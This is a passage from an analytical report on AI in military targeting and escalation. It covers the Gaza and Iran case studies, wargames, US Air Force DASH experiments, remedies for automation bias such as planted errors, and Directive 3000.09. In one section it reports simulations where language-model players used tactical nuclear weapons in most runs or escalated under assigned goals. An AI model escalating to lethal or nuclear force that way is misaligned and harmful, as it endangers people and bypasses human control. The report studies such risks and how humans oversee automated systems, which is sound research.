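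The law may not replace the lost limit, because it mainly weighs each attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage. For example, lawyers might rightly accept as proportionate a type of attack that kills one civilian on average. If software multiplies the number of such attacks, as in Shereshevsky's earlier example, civilian deaths rise by the same factor, even though each attack is as lawful as before.

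A larger supply of targets could also have the opposite effect. A commander who needs to attack 100 targets and has 1,000 to choose from can pick those that endanger the fewest civilians. Heavy bombing might also shorten a war and prevent later deaths. But O'Connor reports that fighting in Iran was still going on after almost nine months and many thousands of strikes, which offers little support for the idea that heavy bombing shortens wars. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

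That confusion could turn the argument into a reinforcing loop. If commanders measure progress by the number of targets they hit, a lack of victory will look like a reason to hit more, and they will want software that finds more. The pace of strikes in Iran shows no such loop. After hitting 1,000 targets on the first day, US forces had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 400 a day after the first day, and the rest of the first month continued at roughly the same rate. However, a limited stock of weapons could have held the pace down even if commanders increasingly wanted to hit more targets, and a month may be too short for them to change how they measure success.

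The number of strikes in Somalia more than doubled, as the argument would predict, but the looser rules could also explain the increase. The Gaza account suggests that demand for targets can also increase the supply. According to the officers, superiors wanted more targets than the software supplied, so staff lowered the cut-off to produce more. If a larger supply also increased demand, as Shany and Shereshevsky expect, the two effects would form a feedback loop, but no public evidence yet covers both effects in the same war.

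### Loops, single failures and open cases

Judged by whether outcomes changed later behaviour over repeated rounds, the cases fall into different groups:

| Case | Judgement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender in Gaza | Part of a reinforcing loop, if the officers' account is right | Logs of review times, rejections and cut-off scores |
| Strikes in Somalia | Undecided | Records of which strikes used Maven |
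| Minab strike | Single failure with causes that go back years | The unpublished inquiry |
| Changes after Minab | Half of a balancing loop | Error rates and human checking before and after |
| Chinese ship | Single failure | How officials found the error, and what they changed |
| Supply of lawful targets | Argument without a direct test | How approval standards change as the supply grows |

Of the three cases, Gaza comes closest to a reinforcing loop. The officers say that a good test result led to less checking, and that a shortage of targets then lowered the standard for choosing them. They do not say that less checking made the system look better, which would close the loop. Their account is also weaker because it relies on a few unnamed people and the Israeli military denies it.

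Minab could move to another row if the inquiry shows that earlier reviews of the building increased confidence in the old label each time they left it unchanged, which would be evidence of the data loop.

For US strikes, some of the necessary records may not exist. A US official said in 2024 that the military had relied on Maven in more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. One of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars (2026) reports that when journalists asked about his death, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is correct, the military cannot compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, and it could be in any of these loops without being able to tell.

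## Wargames and exercises on speed and escalation

In the cases so far, the opponent mainly added time pressure, but opponents also react and may have human-machine teams of their own. Evidence on how two forces with such teams affect each other comes mostly from theory, exercises and wargames, in which players act out a conflict under agreed rules.

### How one side's speed can remove the other's checks

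Suppose that Blue and Red have missile launchers within range of each other, and each detects the other's at the same moment. On both sides, software needs 20 seconds to prepare a shot, a person takes 40 seconds to approve it, and the missile takes 30 seconds to arrive. Both fire after 60 seconds. A competitive loop could then develop as follows:

1. Blue removes its approval step, so it fires after 20 seconds and hits after 50.
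2. Red, which needs 60 seconds, loses its launcher before it can fire.
3. Red learns from this and removes its own approval step.
4. Both sides now fire after 20 seconds. Blue has lost its advantage, and nobody on either side checks for a false detection.

The loop is reinforcing, and neither side can easily leave it on its own, because the first to restore a 40-second check would lose its launcher. But the loop depends on narrow margins. Red could have kept a check of just under 30 seconds and still fired in time, or kept its full check if the missiles had taken 60 seconds to arrive. A side that can hide its launchers also has less need to fire first.

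Red can't see a setting in Blue's software, so a mistaken belief that Blue has removed its check could start the same loop.

Armed forces want this kind of speed. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) explains that planners expect swarms of autonomous weapons to act faster than an enemy can decide. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours of an "arms race in speed". He recalled Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre also said that senior US officers want people to stay in control, and that armed forces can choose how to use the technology.

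In 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode when missiles left them too little time, which is evidence that time pressure can reduce human control. That one side will remove a human check because its rival has done so is still a forecast.

### Predictable rules and runaway results

Two automated systems can produce an extreme result together even if each follows a simple rule. The Register (2011) describes two online booksellers whose software set the price of a biology book. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The other seller's software then set its own price at 1.270589 times that. With *p* for the second seller's price, the rule for each day was

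*p*(*t* + 1) = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p*(*t*) ≈ 1.268*p*(*t*)

The price therefore rose about 27% a day. At that rate, it would take 52 days to go from $100 to the $23.7 million the second seller eventually asked.

The price kept rising, even though the first seller always undercut the second, because the two multipliers had a product greater than 1. Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price. Similarly, if one military always answered an attack with 10% less force and its opponent always answered with 20% more, the force used would grow by 8% a round and double in about nine rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could predict this, but opponents keep theirs secret, and testing one system alone would not reveal the problem.

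In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre warns of a "flash war". He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out roughly $1 trillion in market value, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. Scharre points out that battlefields have nothing similar, and no outside authority can pause the fighting.

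War also differs from algorithmic trading in ways that make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Algorithms can trade for as long as they can exchange messages, but missiles take time to arrive and eventually run out. Runaway escalation therefore seems more plausible in cyber operations than between fleets. But mistakes in war are harder to undo, since a stock exchange can cancel mistaken trades and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. Scharre himself thinks large-scale combat too fast for people might be several decades away.

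### RAND's 2020 wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports a wargame on whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan traces the moves:

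1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. A US cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China just watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
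4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the US and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the US side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

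The two sides had placed people and machines in opposite ways:

| | Who mostly decided | What was mostly at risk | RAND's view of this arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | People | Machines | Escalation less likely, mistakes less costly |
| China | Machines | People | Escalation more likely, mistakes more costly |

RAND reasons that people can intervene when something unexpected happens, and that losing a machine gives a country less reason to retaliate. The game only weakly supports this, because China was also the side that set out to change the situation. Its aims might have led to escalation under either arrangement.

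Unmanned forces also contributed to the escalation. An attack on an empty cargo ship brought in the forces that later killed a submarine crew, though the attack may have seemed low-risk. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls speculating beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She says "It was a different game" after the first human deaths.

RAND's findings include inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems. However, the moves in the game show misunderstanding more clearly than lack of time. The United States and Japan sank the submarine after a human judgement that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship did not depend on machine speed either.

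In the game, the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions, which left China to choose when to escalate while they could mostly only react. Planners who saw this as a reason to remove human checks might delegate more to machines next time. Players also changed their systems' degree of autonomy to signal resolve, so the level of autonomy can itself be a threat in a crisis. Such signals work only if the other side notices and understands them, and RAND expects machines to be worse at this than people, especially when a signal is meant to de-escalate.

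RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends games on other scenarios. Neither country had large forces of this kind at the time, so the players had no real examples to base the machines' behaviour on.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has measured how much time software can save. In 2025 it held a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first sprint, held in April, operators and developers spent two weeks building prototype software for fast-moving battles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

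The second experiment, in August, compared software with human teams. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people.

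The 6,000 solutions produced in an hour come to roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to read them all, so in practice software would have to choose which ones the person sees. Equal accuracy can still mean many errors. The department says that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. If a commander picked three recommendations at random, the chance that all three were valid would be 34% at a 70% validity rate and 73% at a 90% rate. Developers would still need to test the change on new problems, because a correction made after seeing the errors may fit only those errors.

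In September the task was to write courses of action, or detailed tactical plans. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) reports that seven software teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force. According to the blog Indian Defense News, the tasks included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best tool was faster than the planners and made fewer errors.

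Choosing the best of several tools after seeing the results makes the software look somewhat better than it is. Air Force training also does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may have put the planners at a disadvantage, though real wars involve unfamiliar problems too. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that faster planning must be worse, and they strengthen the incentive to delegate to software.

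The effect on the feedback loop depends on how commanders would use the saved time. They could spend it on checking, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said after the second experiment that the output lets them "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Doing several at once would raise the tempo and put more pressure on the opponent to respond faster. DASH measured how fast one side can plan, so it does not show whether an opponent would respond by removing its own checks.

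### Recent games with AI advisers and AI players

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a wargame run by Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which players could choose how much control to keep. Keating played one of China's top military leaders. Keating's group had a new AI defence system that could choose a response to an American attack faster than any person, but it was only 95% accurate in tests. The group kept a human in the loop, but the crisis still worsened within days.

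If the system's errors were independent, it would probably make at least one error over 14 engagements. One group's experience shows that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee control of a crisis, but it cannot show whether automatic fire would have led to a better or worse outcome.

Remote control can also weaken human judgement. Breaking Defense (2024) describes an earlier game, also developed with Hoover, in which the United States and China both deployed large unmanned forces in the South China Sea. The article notes that operators of remotely controlled systems perceive much less of a situation, even when the communications link works.

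Other researchers replace the players with language models, and their results conflict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) contrast their own games with simulations by Kenneth Payne, in which AI players used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. League and Dawson put two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute into a crisis. The AI players avoided war, even when one state received more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

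League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but their results still suggest a real difference from Payne's simulations. At a 95% rate of nuclear use, three runs in a row without it would happen by chance only once in 8,000 tries. The few runs are not enough to explain the difference. League and Dawson's players set their own goals and could make any move, while Payne's had specified goals and chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model that vary the goals and the choice of moves separately.

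Their result is also relevant to RAND's game, in which China's declared aim was to impose its will. An instruction to win may cause escalation whether a person or a machine carries it out.

AI players can also be too calm or too predictable. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system playing the adversary behaved so rationally that it could understate the effects of leaders' psychology and political volatility. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events, apparently repeating history. Worman and Rooney (2025), two wargaming researchers at RAND, warn that using AI to impersonate an enemy leader risks a "mirage of knowledge".

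### The case that human judgement will matter more

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay question whether AI must speed up war. They distinguish prediction, which machines do well, from judgement about what to predict and what to do with the predictions. Machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and data is plentiful, but Goldfarb and Lindsay consider this rare in war, where problems are ambiguous and reliable data is scarce. They therefore expect AI to increase the need for people who can judge which data to collect and which decisions to make. Even junior personnel would need to understand local politics.

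Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument contains a balancing loop. If one side's AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent changes the problem, for example by moving from open country into a city. The first side then needs people to work out what has changed. Opponents would also try to undermine the people the AI depends on. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that wars fought with AI could drag on without a clear result.

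The DASH results count against part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. Current AI can handle more complex military problems than they assume, and the range of tasks that still need people may keep shrinking. But the organisers set the problems, so the experiments did not test how the tools would cope with an opponent who had studied them. The long war in Iran fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation better.

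Both views can be right, but about different timescales. A missile exchange might leave people only seconds to decide, while the war lasts for years and gives commanders time to change who approves what. Keeping people in charge of strategy would not protect against the loop between Blue and Red, which operates within a single engagement.

### Possible paths and their likelihood

A wargame can show that a path to escalation is possible. Before RAND's game, planners might not have considered that sinking an empty ship could lead to a missile attack on a fleet. Wargames also produce evidence about how people reason. An essay in War on the Rocks stresses that players bring their professional beliefs and risk tolerance to the game, and that their reasoning matters as well as their decisions.

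A wargame cannot show how likely the path is. Players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games push people towards action more than reality does. Designers also write assumptions into the rules. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) represented autonomous combat vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* by altering a commercial game's rules and combat statistics, so the outcome partly depended on the numbers they chose.

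Running a game many times does not remove such biases. If a language model escalates in 950 of 1,000 runs, researchers know precisely how often it escalates under those rules, but the chance of escalation in a real crisis could still be 1% or 50%.

Randomised games can at least test single links in a feedback loop. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which experienced national security professionals knew different amounts about a rival's use of AI. A similar experiment could test one link in the speed loop by telling half the teams that their rival had removed its human check, then recording how many removed their own. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to tell each team what its rival chose and continue for several rounds.

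Wargames can also change how likely their outcomes are in reality. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. If a game leads governments to avoid the disaster it simulated, the absence of that disaster does not prove the game wrong.

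## What has been tried to manage the loops

Breaking one link in a reinforcing loop weakens it, for example by giving operators a measure of the machine's accuracy that does not depend on how much they check. Trainers, designers and commanders have tried or proposed remedies for most of the links. Experiments lasting a session or a week support some of these remedies, but very little evidence comes from months of operational use, when the loops would have time to develop.

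### Training that includes failures

Crews that train only with software that works correctly may start out trusting it too much. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a remedy in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated life-support system using software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the researchers let some participants see the software make wrong diagnoses and only told the others that it could.

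Participants who had seen the software fail during training later checked more of the information they needed to confirm a diagnosis, although the training did not eliminate complacency. When the software then gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to have checked little. The experiment is good evidence that experiencing failures increases checking, but it was too small to show how much the training reduces mistakes.

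The kind of automation failure people experience in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. People who had trained with software that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, apparently because their training had prepared them only for missed faults. Training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session.

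The trust equation predicts this fading of training's effect. Refresher sessions would renew the effect, but sessions with far more failures than real operations could teach crews to distrust a good system. The extra checking could also take seconds that an air-defence crew does not have. The Army taught Patriot trainees to question classifications, but similar errors still occurred in later tests.

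### Displays of reasoning and uncertainty

A display can show operators why the machine recommends something and how uncertain the recommendation is, so that they know which outputs to check. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles while software recommended a main plan and an alternative for each mission. The study compared a basic display, one that added the software's reasoning, and one that added both its reasoning and its uncertainty.

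In a laboratory task close to a military one, participants performed better and trusted the software more with each addition. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier studies had found that such displays required extra time and effort.

However, the software's main plan was wrong in three of every eight missions, so participants had good reason to read the explanations. If each explanation took 10 seconds to read, they read for about 27 seconds per error. With software that errs once in 100 outputs, they would read for almost 17 minutes per error. Operators could reasonably stop reading long before that, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would.

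Explanations can also create over-trust. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, mostly from civilian fields, and found that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. The Israeli personnel who accepted more of the software's advice when it came with more detail may therefore not have made more accurate decisions.

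### An independent judgement first

Romeo and Conti consider active verification by users a more promising remedy than explanation alone. One way to encourage it is to have people record their own answer before the machine shows its recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Staff under pressure might look for ways around them.

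People who record their own answer first may still defer to the machine. In Holbrook's drone simulation, every participant recorded an answer first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. They had only a fading memory of a photograph to rely on, whereas an analyst who can look at the image again has evidence to defend the first answer.

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice may replace attachment to the machine's view with attachment to their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

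Requiring reviewers to make a first judgement before they see the machine's answer also takes time. If it adds 15 seconds to a 30-second review, a reviewer's hourly capacity drops from 120 to 80, and a queue grows if 110 recommendations arrive each hour. Requiring a first judgement on a random tenth of recommendations would allow about 114 reviews an hour, which avoids the queue. The sample would also show how often people who haven't seen the machine's answer agree with it. But Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests that months of using the software could bias even these first judgements in its favour.

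### Planting known errors

Airport security has a more direct way to measure how well people check. Software inserts images of guns or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. If a screener flags one, the system reveals that it was a test. It also records the ones the screener misses. Managers therefore know how many of the fake threats each screener catches, even though real ones are extremely rare.

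The same method would expose the low detection rate that the operator in the earlier example cannot see. In that example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The operator checks a random fifth of the 1,000, finds 18 errors and concludes that the machine is 98.2% accurate.

A supervisor now plants 50 known errors. The operator catches about 9 of them, a detection rate of 18%. Because the operator presumably catches real errors at the same rate, the supervisor can estimate how many there are:

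real errors = errors caught ÷ detection rate = 18 ÷ 0.18 = 100

The machine is only 90% accurate. Because of chance, a test with 50 planted errors can narrow the operator's true detection rate to between about 10% and 31%, but that is easily enough to distinguish this operator from one who checks everything and catches 90%.

Giving the crew this estimate would break the link between checking less and seeing fewer errors. One crew in the earlier example made 5 checks for each error it expected per 100 recommendations, and drifted towards checking almost nothing. If it learned from planted errors to expect 10 errors, it would check 50 recommendations and find 4.5 real errors and 45% of the planted ones. Dividing 4.5 by 0.45 gives 10 again, so the crew would have no reason to check less.

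The estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If the operator caught only 45% of the real errors among checked recommendations but 90% of the planted ones, the supervisor would count 9 real errors, estimate 50 in total and put the machine's accuracy at 95%. Supervisors could reduce this problem by planting copies of past mistakes, such as a school still labeled as a military site.

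Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can itself improve detection. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a unit stopped planting errors, its detection rate might therefore fall below the last rate it measured.

The method is riskier on a target list than in baggage screening, where a missed picture of a gun harms nobody. A false target that staff fail to catch could lead to a strike unless someone removes it in time. It could also enter the archive as a confirmed case and make the next version of the software less accurate. Using exercises or a separate stream of old cases would be safer, but staff might behave differently if they knew that nothing was at stake. The method works in baggage screening, but no trial with targeting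 staff appears to have been published.

### Watching how often people accept advice

Larwood and colleagues' failure-mode method looks for possible failures in the exchanges between a person and a machine while designers can still change the system. The method includes monitoring acceptance patterns. A crew that suddenly accepts everything may have stopped reading what it accepts. Acceptance rates are easy to collect because the software already records each decision.

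On its own, though, a high acceptance rate is ambiguous. In the following calculation, every crew catches 90% of the errors in what it checks:

| Crew | Machine's real accuracy | Share checked | Recommendations accepted | Planted errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful crew, weaker machine | 90% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Careless crew, weaker machine | 90% | 20% | 98.2% | 18% |
| Careful crew, better machine | 98% | 100% | 98.2% | 90% |

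The acceptance rate is identical in the last two rows, so a commander who used it to find complacent crews would punish some careful ones. Crews could also learn to reject a few good recommendations to look diligent. Planted errors distinguish complacent crews from careful ones. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented air traffic example, so their proposal has not been tested to see whether it prevents failures in service.

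### Designing the division of work

Other remedies change how people and machines share the work. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues start from how each partner depends on the other. For every part of a task, designers ask who can do it and who could help. They then work out what each partner must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do.

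Under this analysis, the Patriot tactical director in 2003 would have needed to see that the batteries' software was in automatic mode before ordering the launchers to ready. The director might then have predicted that the order would fire a missile.

In 2013, a team using coactive design won a US government contest for controlling simulated robots. This shows that the method can produce a good system under demanding conditions, but the team may have won for other reasons. As a side effect, the method gives operators more information and more ways to intervene, both of which take attention.

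In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) build similar requirements into software that adjusts itself while running. They list eight factors, including calibrated trust and people's ability to redirect the machine. They also warn that a person and a machine can end up working against each other when they pursue competing plans. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft could not detect the conflict.

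Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest, among other things, that software could change the type and frequency of its alerts when a person starts to respond more slowly. This would reduce overload, but with fewer alerts, people may read silence as a sign that all is well. The researchers illustrate their framework with drones for emergency response and do not test it in a military unit.

The most explicit attempt to design military feedback loops comes from Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. They propose that people and AI explain their reasoning to each other and that the AI's authority rise and fall during a mission. In their simulation, authority changes at the rate

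0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

where *T* is the operator's trust, *S* is how closely the two partners agree about the situation, and *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. The last term acts as a brake.

The model was tried on a single hypothetical case, a one-hour planning window for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. With *T* at 0.40, *S* at 0.25 and *σ* at 0.35, the AI's authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. For about half an hour, both partners learn and the plan stays marginally lawful. Trust then collapses faster than oversight can reduce the AI's authority. The plan fails the model's legal test because its proportionality score, which weighs military advantage against civilian harm, is positive for only 44% of the window.

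The equation helps explain why the brake takes effect so late. With *σ* fixed at 0.35, the brake contributes only 0.0875. Even if the partners shared no understanding, authority would keep rising until trust fell below about 0.19. If the brake's weight were 1 instead of 0.25, authority would fall from the start. The result therefore depends heavily on numbers the authors chose.

The design also gives the machine more authority as trust rises. If trust is high only because the operator checks little, the system would respond to over-trust by automating more. In the printed equations, workload falls faster when people do more of the work by hand, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

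For Maathuis and Cools, the model's behaving as expected is a sign that it is effective, but no person took part in the simulation, so their design is untested on military teams. They cite a separate experiment on human-robot search and rescue, in which structured mutual learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Among remedies that change the division of work over time, the short return to manual control has better support, though the laboratory evidence covers only effects within one session.

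### US Directive 3000.09

Military rules can require such remedies, although few describe them in detail. The Pentagon issued the main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

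Several of the directive's clauses address links in the loops. Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and systems must pass realistic tests. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, officials must verify that training and procedures help people understand its limits in realistic conditions, and the armed forces must review that training periodically. The directive does not specify how many errors a trained operator should catch, so a unit could comply without knowing its operators' detection rate.

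The directive also leaves out much of the software that now influences targeting. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* that it excludes systems that are not weapons, and gives the example of three tools from a 2020 Army demonstration. One combined data from many sensors, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. Together they covered most of the path to an attack, but the directive applied to none of them because none was a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system.

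On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement. Annual reviews would shorten the delay between an error and a change in policy, which matters when the software changes every few months. Revising the directive quickly also carries risks. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it would limit the dangers if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

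However, Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft surveys and helped write earlier US policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum showed more continuity than change. The outlet adds that the safeguards will depend heavily on the new directive's details. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee backed rules that emphasise human judgement but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

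According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also requires prior approval before anyone changes or disables an AI system that US forces depend on. This could help keep crews' trust calibrated, because their experience with a system is a poor guide to how it will behave after a supplier has changed it without telling them. But if the supplier discovers a fault, waiting for approval further delays the correction.

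### International texts

US allies use different words for a similar idea, according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. A commander could satisfy any of these phrases with either a careful review or a quick one, because none specifies what the reviewer must be able to do.

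The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is more specific about training. The US-led declaration is not legally binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike the US directive, it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. The experiments on failure training suggest that such a clause could help, provided that trainees see the machine fail and are not just told that it can.

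At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Drafts from 2025 listed reducing automation bias among the measures states should take. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting negotiations based on the draft. The draft focuses on weapons, which leaves the same gap as Directive 3000.09, because an officer can follow bad advice just as easily from software that isn't connected to a weapon.

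The United States and China made a broader statement of intent in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

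Even a written promise would do little to slow the speed loop between Blue and Red, because neither side could verify that the other was keeping its check.

### The dispute over mandatory human approval

There are strong arguments for requiring a person to approve every attack. People can sometimes notice what the software was not built to detect. In 2003, officers at one Patriot battery had time to study the flight data and did not fire on a friendly F/A-18 that their display showed as a missile. The requirement also makes someone responsible for the decision. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC): "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans."

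Human approval also slows an operation. Annett and Giordano observe that friction used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. Because each review takes time, even a reviewer who catches no errors limits how fast errors can multiply. This limit lasts only if commanders don't shorten the review or add reviewers who catch no more errors.

DiNapoli mainly objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for what the human does. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on meets the description as well as one who understands the target. An operator authorises the US Army's C-RAM system to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, but has so little time that a former operator described the task as close to the limit of human reactions.

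Officials can also use the phrase "in the loop" to describe rules that do not contain it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. DiNapoli says the concept appears nowhere in the department's policy. The directive explicitly covers weapons that can attack without further operator intervention.

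A nominal reviewer may even make the system around them worse. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that rules for human oversight of government algorithms let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the harm. They add that some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can therefore gain legally by adding a person, whether or not that person changes anything. These are civilian rules, but a military that promised human approval could face a similar temptation.

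Blaming the reviewer can also prevent an organisation from learning. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Steering control had accidentally shifted from one station to another, which confused the crew. In its first report, the Navy mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. Civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. An organisation that accepted only the first explanation would retrain or punish the crew and leave the same controls on other ships.

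DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with "meaningful human control", defined as a person's ability to understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can exercise this control when they design and test the system, operate it or supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. On this view, someone who oversees a swarm of drones doesn't need to approve each action, as long as they get prompt feedback and can correct the swarm.

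The proposal rightly gives weight to testing, but it does not specify how much testing would make up for a given reduction in supervision. Most earlier definitions also require the ability to intervene, a requirement DiNapoli considers too strict. The ICRC doubts whether control during development and deployment is enough once a weapon selects targets on its own. Patriot's history supports that doubt, because crews' training did not reflect what the tests had found. Outdated target data, as at Minab, can also cause errors long after the software has been tested.

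Annett and Giordano propose a system, SYNTHComm, that would keep mandatory human approval but concentrate it at set thresholds of escalation. Its software would make its outputs transparent and keep logs that others can audit. Commanders would involve people more in high-risk situations and allow more autonomy when time is short.

These two instructions conflict when a decision is both dangerous and urgent, as when a radar track might be an incoming missile or a friendly jet. Annett and Giordano do not explain which instruction should take priority, and they report no test of the system. Thresholds also give people a reason to describe an action as just below one. The system's logs may be its most useful part, since they could show which strikes used AI and record review times and rejections, which are missing for Gaza.

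### What effective approval requires

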